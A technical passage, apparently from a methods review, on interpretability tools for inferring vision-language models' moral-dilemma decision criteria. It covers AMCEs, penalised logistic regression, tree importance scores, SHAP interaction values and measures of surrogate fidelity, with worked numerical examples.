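The AMCE of high status is −20 percentage points, or −0.20. If the attributes vary independently, it is the difference between the two averages in the bottom row. Molitor and colleagues show that it also equals a coefficient in an ordinary least-squares regression on the one-hot columns, with one value of each attribute left out as the baseline. This holds even if the attributes interact.

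The AMCE depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. If three quarters of the cases had a ratio of 1:10, the same VLM would have an AMCE of −10 points. The average also does not show that status matters only when the numbers are equal. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes that AMCEs may miss interactions, where the effect of one attribute depends on another. The VLM that favours matching colours is an extreme example, because both colours have an AMCE of zero. A researcher can calculate the AMCE separately for each ratio and subtract, which gives the average component interaction effect described in *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023). This effect is 40 points in the table. However, the method works only for combinations that the researcher thinks to check.

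AMCEs are well suited to comparing many models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) calculated nine AMCEs for each of 52 language models. GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for human respondents. On a scale where positive values favour pedestrians over passengers, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored −0.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.7. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) found that telling GPT-4o it was a progressive person could reverse its preference for people of higher status.

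Because every model has the same nine numbers, researchers can also measure how far each model is from the human average. Takemoto (2026) did this for 75 model configurations in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a distance about 21% smaller. There is no equally obvious way to measure the distance between trees, since two trees with different tests in different places can still make similar predictions.

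### Logistic regression and perfect separation

Logistic regression predicts individual answers, as a tree does, but gives each feature a single coefficient:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of "yes", the *x*s are the one-hot columns, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. The constant α captures any general tendency to say "yes". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses such a constant to account for models' average bias towards the option labelled A.

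The method fails when the features separate the answers perfectly. Suppose a VLM says "yes" in all 50 cases where acting saves a human at the expense of a dog, and "no" in all 50 cases where it saves a dog at the expense of a human. However large the coefficient is, a larger one fits slightly better, so the best estimate is infinite. Software may still print a finite number, but according to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, this number depends on when the program stops calculating.

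Yang and colleagues dealt with this by using Firth's penalised logistic regression on the Single Feature subset. Ordinary logistic regression maximises the log-likelihood *l*(β), which measures how well the coefficients fit the answers. Firth's version, as *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (2020) sets it out, maximises

*l*(β) + ½ ln |*I*(β)|.

The added term penalizes extreme coefficients because it contains the determinant of the information matrix *I*(β), which shrinks towards zero as the coefficients grow towards infinity. In the dog example, this has the same effect as adding half a "yes" and half a "no" to each group of 50. The odds of "yes" become 50.5 to 0.5 in one group and 0.5 to 50.5 in the other, and the coefficient is 2 × ln(101), or about 9.2.

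Yang and colleagues say that this method gives "finite, unbiased estimates" even in such cases. The estimates are always finite, but the method reduces bias without eliminating it, as *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) explains. Under perfect separation, the coefficient also depends on the number of cases. With 500 in each group instead of 50, it would be 13.8, even though the VLM behaves the same way. Such a coefficient shows the direction of a preference and that there were no exceptions, but its size is a poor guide to how strong the preference is compared with others.

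The penalty also pulls predicted probabilities towards 50% (*Progression to the mean*, 2026). If a VLM answers "yes" in all ten cases, a Firth regression with only a constant predicts a 95% probability of "yes" rather than 100%. With thousands of cases, the pull is negligible. The R package *logistf*, which fits Firth regressions, includes two variants that correct this bias.

### When interactions justify a tree

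An additive model gives each feature its own score and sums the scores. Vidal and Ferry count such models among the easiest to understand. Whether one is good enough depends on the kind of rule the VLM's answers follow.

Some rules that are simple to write as a sum require a large tree. Suppose a VLM effectively gives one point for each of nine two-valued characteristics and says "yes" at five points or more. A regression can express this with nine equal coefficients, but an ordinary tree needs 252 leaves to reproduce it exactly. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN could express it with a single test, because it allows tests such as "at least five of these nine conditions hold".

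The reverse is true of the rule about matching colours, which a tree can express with four leaves but an additive regression cannot express. A regression that includes the product of the two colours can also express the rule, and it would find the pattern immediately, whereas a greedy tree might miss it.

In the Interaction subset, a regression could include every pair of features. Nine two-valued characteristics and a ratio with four possible values give 12 single terms and 63 products of pairs, which is few for 2,048 configurations. Such a regression would be a serious alternative to the random forest, because Yang and colleagues read only single features and pairs from the forest. Trees have a clearer advantage when combinations of three or more features matter, or when a feature such as age has thresholds that nobody knows in advance.

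An apparent interaction may also arise because effects are measured in probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose high status always lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1. It then lowers a probability of 50% to 27%, but a probability of 90% only to 77%. Logistic regression can describe this without an interaction, while a forest that predicts probabilities has to represent it as one. Interactions in a forest therefore do not by themselves show that a simpler model would have failed.

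A direct way to test whether a simpler model would do is to fit an additive regression, a regression with all pairs and a forest to the same training configurations, then compare their predictions on the held-out configurations. With 410 test configurations, a difference of a percentage point or so may be due to chance. Freedman and Toni used an additive model as their main surrogate, and their headline results changed only slightly when they tried two alternatives. Yang and colleagues compared four tree-based methods but report no regression on the Interaction subset, so it is unknown how much of the forest's results a simpler model would reproduce.

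## How are the criteria read from the trained trees?

A random forest has too many trees to read, so researchers calculate summaries of how it uses each feature. The forest only approximates the VLM, and the summary leaves out much of the forest. A poorly chosen summary can therefore suggest the wrong criteria even if the forest predicts the VLM's outputs perfectly.

Suppose a VLM answers trolley cases that differ in only two ways: whether acting saves more lives than it costs (Q), and whether there is a doctor among the people it would save (D). Each feature is present in half of the cases, independently of the other. A forest has learned the VLM's exact probability of "yes" for each combination:

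| | No doctor | Doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more lives saved | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| More lives saved | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The doctor raises the probability of a "yes" by 0.10 when acting doesn't save more lives than it takes, and by 0.30 when it does. A good summary should show that lives saved matter more than the doctor, that both make the VLM more likely to answer "yes", and that each strengthens the other's effect.

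### Replacing the forest with one tree

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes an algorithm that compiles a forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction for every input. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in the worst case. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the forest is NP-hard.

The algorithm divides the possible inputs into cells within which the forest's output cannot change, then searches over blocks of neighbouring cells. If the forest uses *h* different thresholds for a feature, that feature multiplies the number of cells by *h* + 1 and the number of blocks by (*h* + 1)(*h* + 2)/2. The 22 one-hot columns of the Interaction subset produce about 4.2 million cells and 31 billion blocks. Most of the cells describe impossible cases, such as a person who is both black and white. Nine binary columns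 and one numerical column for the ratio of lives produce only 2,048 cells and 196,830 blocks. An exact search therefore looks feasible for the trolley cases if the researcher codes them compactly, although the resulting tree could still have hundreds of leaves.

Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster method for larger problems. Its tree still matches the forest's predictions on every input but may not be the smallest tree that does, according to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023).

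A born-again tree reproduces the forest's majority vote but discards the probabilities, which is a more serious drawback for recovering criteria. In the example, the vote is "yes" whenever acting saves more lives and "no" otherwise. The smallest equivalent tree has two leaves and a single test, which does not involve the doctor.

### Impurity and permutation importance

Other summaries give each feature an importance score. Impurity importance, also called gain, is the total reduction in impurity from all splits on a feature. In the example, the Gini impurity is 0.500 before any split, 0.375 after a split on lives saved and 0.350 after a further split on the doctor. This gives lives saved a score of 0.125 and the doctor a score of 0.025. A tree that tests the doctor first makes identical predictions, but the scores become 0.130 for lives saved and 0.020 for the doctor.

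The difference is small here, but the order of the tests can also reverse a conclusion. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for anyone else. The second adds 10 to the risk of any patient with a cough, so cough matters more. But the second tree tests for cough first, while the first tree tests for it second. With one patient for each combination of symptoms, the reduction in squared error from splitting on cough is therefore 3,200 in the first tree but only 2,500 in the second. Lundberg and colleagues call a measure inconsistent if a feature's score can fall when the model relies on it more. Counting how often a feature appears in splits is also inconsistent.

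Impurity importance also exaggerates differences between effect sizes. On average, lives saved raise the probability of "yes" by 0.50 and the doctor raises it by 0.20, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Impurity depends on squared differences in probability, so the ratio of their importance scores is larger, at 5 to 1 or 6.5 to 1 depending on the tree.

Permutation importance measures how much the surrogate's error rises when the researcher shuffles one column of the test data, so that its values no longer belong to the right cases. Lundberg and colleagues consider this measure consistent, but the result depends on how error is defined. If the surrogate predicts whichever answer is more probable, it agrees with the VLM in 75% of the example cases. Shuffling the number of lives saved lowers this agreement to 50%. Shuffling whether a doctor is present does not change it, because the more probable answer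 never depends on the doctor. The doctor's importance is therefore zero, even though a doctor can raise the probability of "yes" by 30 percentage points. An error measure based on probabilities would avoid this problem.

Shuffling can also produce impossible cases. If a researcher shuffles the column for "black" but not the column for "white", about half of the cases describe a person who is both or neither. Neither kind of importance shows whether a feature makes "yes" more or less likely.

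### SHAP values

A SHAP value is the part of one prediction attributed to one feature. SHAP comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who produced it. It starts from the forest's average prediction, reveals a case's features one at a time, and attributes each change in the expected prediction to the feature just revealed.

In the case with both more lives saved and a doctor, the prediction is 0.90, while the average prediction is 0.50. If lives saved is added first, the expected prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and adding the doctor raises it to 0.90, so lives saved contributes 0.25 and the doctor 0.15. If the doctor is added first, the expected prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then to 0.90, so the doctor contributes 0.10 and lives saved 0.30. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders, which are 0.275 for lives saved and 0.125 for the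 doctor.

For *M* features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*ₓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*ₓ(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. The term *f*ₓ(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, there are two such sets, and the fraction is ½ for each.

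The two SHAP values add up to 0.40, which is the difference between the prediction and the average. Lundberg and colleagues call this property local accuracy. They also require consistency, and that a feature which never changes the expected prediction gets no credit. Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets all three conditions. An older method, by Saabas, follows only the order in which a tree tests the features, so it would give the doctor 0.15 or 0.10 depending on the tree.

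### Separating joint effects

A SHAP value mixes a feature's own effect with its share of any joint effects. SHAP interaction values separate them. For two features *i* and *j*, the basic quantity is

∇ᵢⱼ(*S*) = *f*ₓ(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *f*ₓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*ₓ(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *f*ₓ(*S*).

This is the change from revealing both features, minus the changes from revealing each alone. The interaction value is a weighted sum over all sets *S* that contain neither feature:

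Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 2)! / (2(*M* − 1)!) ] × ∇ᵢⱼ(*S*).

The 2 in the denominator splits the joint effect equally between two matrix entries, Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ. Subtracting a feature's share of each joint effect from its SHAP value gives its main effect, Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Φᵢⱼ, where the sum is over all other features *j*.

In the case with both features, ∇ is 0.90 − 0.75 − 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.05. The matrix therefore has two entries of 0.025, and the main effects are 0.275 − 0.025 = 0.25 for lives saved and 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.10 for the doctor. The same calculation for all four cases gives:

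| Case | Prediction | Main effect of lives saved | Main effect of doctor | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| More lives only | 0.60 | +0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Doctor only | 0.30 | −0.25 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Neither | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

In each row, the average of 0.50 plus the three effects equals the prediction.

These numbers are smaller than the effects found by comparing averages. The main effect of lives saved is half of its AMCE of 0.50, because SHAP measures each case from the average prediction, while the AMCE measures the full change from one value to the other. A doctor adds 0.30 when acting saves more lives and 0.10 otherwise, a difference of 0.20, but the joint effect is only a quarter of that difference. Comparisons between main and joint effects in a SHAP matrix therefore need to account for their different scales.

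The matrix also has no entries for effects of three or more features. Suppose three features together add 0.06 to a prediction, but any one or two of them alone add nothing. The formulas give a joint effect of 0.03 to each of the three pairs and a main effect of −0.01 to each feature. A rule that needs all three features would look like three rules about pairs. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) introduced TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes interactions of any order for tree ensembles. It also recommends user studies on whether people understand a model better when they see the higher-order effects, whose number grows exponentially.

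### What TreeExplainer computes

The formulas require *f*ₓ(*S*) for every set of features. With 22 features, there are about 4.2 million sets for each case, which would be slow to evaluate one by one. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeExplainer, which computes the exact result much faster for trees.

To find *f*ₓ(*S*), TreeExplainer follows a case down each tree. It takes the branch that fits the case if the tested feature is known, and otherwise takes both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way. If only the doctor is known in the example, a tree that tests lives saved first gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60. The fast version goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each leaf, without listing the sets.

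For *M* features and *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, the running time grows as *TLD*² instead of *TL*2^*M*. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds. Interaction values take roughly *M* times as long, because the algorithm has to run twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as known and once as unknown.

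TreeExplainer's values are exact for the forest, with no sampling error, but the method cannot correct a forest that misrepresents the VLM. Weighting by training cases is a convention, and Lundberg and colleagues offer an alternative that treats the features as independent and averages over a set of background cases. The two methods should nearly agree when attributes vary independently, as in the Interaction subset, but they can differ when several columns encode one attribute.

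SHAP values can be calculated for a model's answers without a surrogate, but this takes many more requests. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) did this for four language models that predicted outcomes such as bankruptcy from tables of financial data. With 21 features, its sampling method needed about 440 model calls to explain one case, or 110,000 for the 250 cases sampled from a dataset. An alternative method would have taken about 2,205 calls per case. By comparison, Yang and colleagues needed 10,240 answers per mode to train a surrogate, and could then explain any number of cases without querying the VLM again.

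### From single cases to general criteria

A SHAP matrix describes one case, whereas a criterion is a pattern across many. Yang and colleagues combined the matrices as follows:

1. TreeExplainer computes an interaction matrix for each case in the test set.
2. The mean absolute value of each entry gives the size of that effect.
3. The correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values gives the direction of its main effect.
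4. The plain mean of the raw interaction values shows whether two features reinforce each other (synergy) or work against each other (interference).
5. Normalisation turns all the main and interaction effects into relative contributions.

They then grouped the contributions into quantity, character and action bias, which is a general tendency to act or refuse whatever the outcome.

Taking absolute values in the second step keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out. In the example, this gives 0.25 for lives saved, 0.10 for the doctor and 0.025 for each of the two joint entries. The joint effect is 0.05 if both entries count and 0.025 if only one does. Yang and colleagues do not say which they used.

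Absolute values also prevent random errors from cancelling out. The 22 columns form 231 pairs, so if noise alone gave each pair an average joint effect of 0.001, the total would be 0.23, almost as large as the main effect of lives saved. A researcher can estimate this noise by shuffling the VLM's answers among the configurations, training a new forest and repeating the calculation. AlMarri and colleagues recommend randomisation tests of this kind, in which the explanations should break down.

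Another limitation of the mean is that it depends on how common a feature is. A feature that is present in 10% of cases and changes the probability by 0.80 has a mean absolute main effect of 0.144, while a feature that is present in half the cases and changes it by only 0.30 has a mean of 0.15. The two look about equally important, although the rarer feature nearly decides the answer whenever it appears. This affects the ratio columns in the Interaction subset, where each ratio occurs in a quarter of the cases. Lundberg and colleagues plot the SHAP values of each case, which makes rare but large effects visible. They used such plots to find uncommon factors that greatly raised the risk of death in US population data.

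The correlation in the third step usually gets the direction right for a feature with two values, but it doesn't measure the strength of the effect. In the example, each feature's main effect has a correlation of exactly 1 with the feature's values, and the doctor's would still be 1 if its effect were a hundred times smaller. For a feature with many values, the correlation can miss an effect altogether. If a VLM favours both children and elderly people over everyone else, the correlation with age may be close to zero. AlMarri and colleagues also used correlations to find the direction, and classed anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, which would make this VLM appear indifferent to age.

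### Why the plain mean cannot show synergy

The fourth step fails in a balanced design. In the example, the joint effects in the four cases are 0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.05, so their mean is zero even though the two features reinforce each other.

The result also holds for other numbers. An interaction value measures how far a combination departs from what we would expect on average from its parts. When the features are independent, the positive and negative departures balance out over all the combinations. This is also true with more features and with joint effects of any order.

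A second invented VLM shows what the plain mean misses. It has the same average and the same main effects as the first, but the opposite interaction:

| Case | First VLM | Second VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| More lives only | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Doctor only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When acting saves more lives, a doctor matters more for the first VLM but less for the second, adding 0.10 instead of 0.30. All five steps give the same result for both VLMs, including a mean absolute joint effect of 0.05 and a plain mean of zero.

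With real data the mean would rarely be exactly zero, because the test set is not perfectly balanced and each tree trains on a random resample. Its sign depends on which feature combinations happen to be overrepresented. Suppose 52% of the test cases have both features or neither. The plain mean is then 0.002 for the first VLM. If only 48% do, it is −0.002, and the researcher would conclude that the features interfere with each other.

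One simple fix is to average the joint effect only over cases that have both features, which gives +0.05 for the first VLM and −0.05 for the second. Another is to compare the doctor's effect with and without more lives saved, which gives +0.20 and −0.20 and is easier to interpret. The flaw does not invalidate the interaction sizes that Yang and colleagues report, since those come from absolute values. But because of it, researchers cannot use their method to determine whether a VLM treats a "female doctor" as more or less than the sum of "female" and "doctor".

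### Several columns for one attribute

TreeExplainer treats each one-hot column as a separate feature, even though columns that encode the same attribute depend on each other. In the Interaction subset, for example, a person who is not black is white, so a forest can make the same split with either column. If half of its trees use a column for "doctor" and half use a column for "no doctor", each column gets 0.05 of the doctor's main effect of 0.10. Both columns would then rank below a feature whose effect of 0.06 is not split between columns.

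Vidal and Ferry discuss a general form of this problem, the Rashomon effect, in which models that perform almost equally well rely on different features. Two forests trained on one-hot columns can easily make identical predictions while assigning the most importance to different columns.

For an attribute with two values, adding the two columns restores the full effect, because both columns push the prediction in the same direction in every case. The four columns for the ratio of lives can push in opposite directions, so the result depends on whether the researcher adds them before or after taking absolute values. Suppose a tree predicts 0.80 at a ratio of 1:10, 0.20 at 1:1 and 0.50 at both 1:2 and 1:5. It tests first for 1:10 and then for 1:1. At a ratio of 1:5, the prediction equals the average, so the ratio as a whole should get no credit. TreeExplainer gives −0.0875 to the column for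 1:10 and +0.0875 to the column for 1:1. These sum to zero if the researcher adds them first, but to 0.175 if the researcher takes absolute values first.

Taking absolute values first raises the average contribution over all four ratios from 0.15 to 0.24. Yang and colleagues describe starting with absolute values and do not mention combining columns, so their procedure may overstate the contribution of quantity relative to the two-valued characteristics.

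The same tree produces a misleading joint effect. The mean interaction between the columns for 1:10 and 1:1 is about −0.02, which would count as interference, although no trolley case can have both ratios. Using a single numerical column for the ratio would solve both problems, as would treating all the columns of one attribute as a single player, which TreeExplainer reveals all at once or not at all.

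### Grouping the effects and defining action bias

After normalisation, lives saved contributes 62.5% in the example, the doctor 25% and their interaction 12.5%. These shares depend on the scale. TreeExplainer normally explains the probabilities of a random forest but the log-odds of a boosted model, because boosting adds up its trees in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, the shares are about 57%, 28% and 15%. A share can also rise because another effect has fallen, and this applies to the percentages that Yang and colleagues obtained.

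A researcher who sorts the contributions into quantity and character also has to decide where joint effects belong. The 12.5% involves both, so quantity's share of the total is 75% if the 12.5% counts as quantity and 62.5% if it counts as character. Yang and colleagues show some interactions separately, such as those between attributes of one person and those between attributes of two people, but they do not explain how they treat joint effects when they divide the total between quantity and character.

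It is less clear how action bias is calculated, because Yang and colleagues give no formula for it. It cannot come from the interaction matrix alone, because every entry there measures a departure from the average prediction, and a tendency that is the same in every case is part of that average.

The average prediction is therefore the natural starting point for measuring action bias, and it can be used in at least two ways. The first is to measure its distance from 0.50, the value for a VLM with no preference between "yes" and "no", which gives an action bias of zero in the example. The second is to count the average itself as a contribution, adding 0.50 to the features' total of 0.40. Action bias then makes up 56% of the result, and the share attributed to lives saved falls from 62.5% to 28%. The choice of method determines whether the same VLM appears to respond only to the case or to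 be driven mostly by a fixed tendency.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the measure would have to look for the exact calculation in the code repository linked from Yang and colleagues' project page. Until someone confirms the definition, it is safer to use the average share of "yes" answers in each mode, which needs no surrogate and has an obvious meaning.

### Reading the answers without a forest

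With the Interaction subset, the other effects can be computed without the forest too. The subset contains every combination of its attributes, so *f*ₓ(*S*) can be the share of "yes" answers among all the cases that match *x* on the attributes in *S*. Ten attributes give only 1,024 sets. The resulting SHAP values would describe the VLM's own answers, which would remove one of the two layers of approximation and all the complications of one-hot columns.

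Main effects and pairs would be fairly precise. For a two-valued characteristic, the main effect compares 5,120 answers with another 5,120, and a pair of such characteristics splits the answers into four groups of 2,560. The full explanation of a single configuration would be much noisier, since it depends partly on the five answers to that configuration. A forest can reduce this noise by also using the answers to similar configurations. It becomes necessary when the cases cover only some of the possible combinations, because a model then has to estimate the averages for the missing ones.

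## How is fidelity measured, and how much is enough?

SHAP values and importance scores describe the VLM only if the surrogate closely predicts the VLM's answers. Fidelity measures how closely it predicts them on configurations held out of training.

Fidelity is different from accuracy, because a flexible model learns some noise and a faithful surrogate reproduces it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, examined both for models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, query each model and write a surrogate for it. The surrogates matched the models' predictions closely, but of 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra read from eight of the models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later.

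### Four measures

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of *n* test cases in which the surrogate *g* predicts the answer that the VLM *h* gave:

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *h*(*x*ᵢ)].

The term in the sum is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If the VLM says "yes" in a share *q* of cases and the surrogate in a share *r*, two unrelated sets of answers with these shares would agree in about *A*ₑ = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) of cases. Kappa is

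κ = (*A* − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Log loss uses the surrogate's probability of "yes", *p*ᵢ, instead of its verdict. With *y*ᵢ = 1 if the VLM said "yes" and 0 if it said "no",

log loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

Lower log loss is better, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. If the VLM's answer is "no", a predicted probability of 50% for "yes" gives a loss of 0.69, while a prediction of 99% gives 4.6.

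R² compares *p*ᵢ with the VLM's own probability of "yes", πᵢ. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use it to score local surrogates, but it works in the same way for global ones:

R² = 1 − Σ(πᵢ − *p*ᵢ)² / Σ(πᵢ − π̄)².

Here π̄ is the VLM's average probability of "yes". R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that always predicts π̄, and negative for one that does worse.

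The choice of measure affects which criteria a researcher can detect. Take the invented VLM from the previous section, whose probability of "yes" depends on whether acting saves more lives and whether a doctor is among those saved. Three surrogates score as follows:

| Surrogate | Agreement | Kappa | Log loss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Uses lives saved only | 75% | 0.50 | 0.562 | 0.83 |
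| Uses lives saved and the doctor | 75% | 0.50 | 0.527 | 1 |

Only log loss and R² detect the doctor's effect. Agreement and kappa miss it for the same reason agreement-based permutation importance did.

R² is also stricter than correlation. Suppose a surrogate always predicts half of the VLM's probability, so that 0.90 becomes 0.45 and 0.20 becomes 0.10. The correlation is 1, but R² is −0.08 and the surrogate never predicts "yes". Correlation ignores errors in the overall level of the predictions, so it can't show whether the surrogate has captured the VLM's general tendency to act.

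Log loss can be computed from the VLM's yes-or-no answers alone, but R² requires its probabilities. Yang and colleagues ran LLaVA and the two Qwen models themselves, so they could have recorded the probability of "yes" as well as the answer. Some commercial services return probabilities for the most likely tokens, and others return none. The share of "yes" answers across the five renderings of a configuration is a rough substitute for the probability, but it only changes in steps of 20 percentage points.

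### When one answer dominates

The constant surrogate described earlier agrees 98% of the time with a VLM that nearly always outputs "yes", but its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 98%.

Suppose the VLM answers "no" in 20 of 1,000 test cases. A forest also predicts "no" in 20 cases, and 12 of these match the VLM. The forest agrees with the VLM in 98.4% of all cases, compared with 98.0% for a surrogate that always predicts "yes", but its kappa is 0.59. Raw agreement therefore barely reflects the forest's ability to predict some of the VLM's "no" answers.

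Log loss needs a similar comparison. A surrogate that predicts a 98% chance of "yes" for every case uses no features, yet its log loss is 0.10, far below the 0.69 of a coin toss. Kappa could be very different on another test set, because the 20 "no" answers may come from as few as four configurations.

### The noise ceiling

A VLM can give different answers for two renderings of the same configuration. A surrogate that receives only the configuration has to predict the same answer for both, which puts an upper limit on its fidelity, called the noise ceiling.

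Suppose 60% of configurations get five identical answers, and the other 40% get four answers of one kind and one of the other. The best possible surrogate predicts the more common answer every time. It is right for all the renderings of the consistent configurations and for 80% of the renderings of the others, so its agreement is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 80% = 92%.

No surrogate that uses only the configuration can do better on these answers. A surrogate with 90% agreement would be close to the best possible.

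For new renderings, the 92% ceiling is slightly too high, because the calculation picks the more common answer after seeing all five. If a VLM answered at random, the same calculation would give an average ceiling of about 69%, although the true ceiling would be 50%. The share of rendering pairs with matching answers gives a lower bound, because the best surrogate must do at least as well as using one rendering's answer to predict another's. When the answers split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs match, so the lower bound is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%. Apart from sampling error, the true ceiling is between 84% and 92%.

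The ceiling probably differs between modes. Layout and textures can affect a VLM directly only when it receives the image, and Yang and colleagues report that the models answered less consistently in image mode. If the ceiling were 98% for text and 88% for images, 85% agreement would leave 13 percentage points unexplained in text mode but only 3 in image mode.

What counts as noise also depends on the list of features. If a VLM treats soldiers and doctors differently, but the surrogate receives only "high status" for both, the VLM's answers will appear inconsistent. Adding the exact profession as a feature would raise the ceiling on fidelity.

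### The missing figures in the moral dilemma study

Yang and colleagues chose the random forest partly for its high fidelity, but neither the March 2026 version of their paper nor their project page gives fidelity figures. The released dataset contains the images, paragraphs and configurations but not the VLMs' answers, so calculating fidelity would require querying the six models again. In June 2026, an author's website still listed the study as a preprint.

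Without these figures, a reader cannot tell how well the forests predict the VLMs' answers. The published contributions do not show this either, because they are normalised to add up to 100% even for a forest that has learned only noise.

Since 18 of the 22 columns describe characters, a forest that spread its credit evenly over the columns would give character about 82% of the main effects. If a VLM's answers became harder to predict in image mode, the forest might spread its credit more evenly, and character's share could rise even if the VLM did not respond more strongly to anyone's identity. Fidelity figures for each mode would show whether this is a serious concern.

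The study needs a set of figures for each of its 18 surrogates. An invented example for one VLM shows why agreement alone would not be enough:

| | Text mode | Image mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a surrogate that always says "yes" | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement of the forest | 88% | 91% |
| Kappa of the forest | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Noise ceiling | 95% | 97% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 80% | 14% |

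The last row shows the forest's improvement over the constant surrogate as a percentage of the largest improvement the ceiling allows. In text mode, this is (88 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 80%. In image mode, the forest has learned very little about what distinguishes one case from another, even though its agreement is slightly higher than in text mode.

Each set should also include log loss and the number of test configurations. With 410 test configurations and 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points if the surrogate and the model agree on either all five renderings of a configuration or none of them.

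### Tests beyond agreement

Other researchers have set stricter standards for surrogates. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three models. These models receive a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. A rule counted as faithful if it met four conditions:

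- Its probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Its answers had a kappa of at least 0.8 with the model's on held-out data.
- It still held after an intervention that preserved only the parts of the model named in the rule.

For TabPFNv2, the rule was a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the attention the model gives each row in a late layer. This rule met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets. For TabICLv2, the rule was to choose the class whose average example is nearest to the new row in the model's internal representation, and it met the conditions on 43. A voting rule for the third model, Mitra, had a correlation of 0.89, which would have been enough if correlation were the only condition, but it missed the standard because its accuracy was 4.5 points too low.

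Models with similar accuracy can reach their predictions in quite different ways. The three models are almost equally accurate, at about 85% to 86%, but their rules are not interchangeable. When Biloš and colleagues used TabICLv2's rule to read out TabPFNv2's predictions, accuracy fell by 33 points. TabICLv2's accuracy fell by 40 points when they used the voting rule.

These conditions need some changes to apply to VLMs and moral dilemmas. Moral dilemmas have no correct answers, so the natural replacement for the accuracy condition is to compare the shares of "yes" answers. A kappa of 0.8 may also be impossible to achieve. If the answers are evenly divided and the noise ceiling is 84%, no surrogate can have a kappa above 0.68. The intervention requires access to the model's internals, so people who study a commercial VLM have to change its inputs instead.

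In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. Their surrogates are language models rather than readable trees, but the same distinction between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons applies. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers measured how well one model's log-odds predicted another's, then deleted one sentence at a time and compared the resulting changes in log-odds. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for the original log-odds, 0.451 for the changes from deleting a sentence, and 0.168 for the changes from deleting a single word.

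The value for sentences, 0.451, was well above the 0.175 from shuffled effects and well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 from repeated runs, so noise alone does not explain it. The models shared some of their reasons but differed on many.

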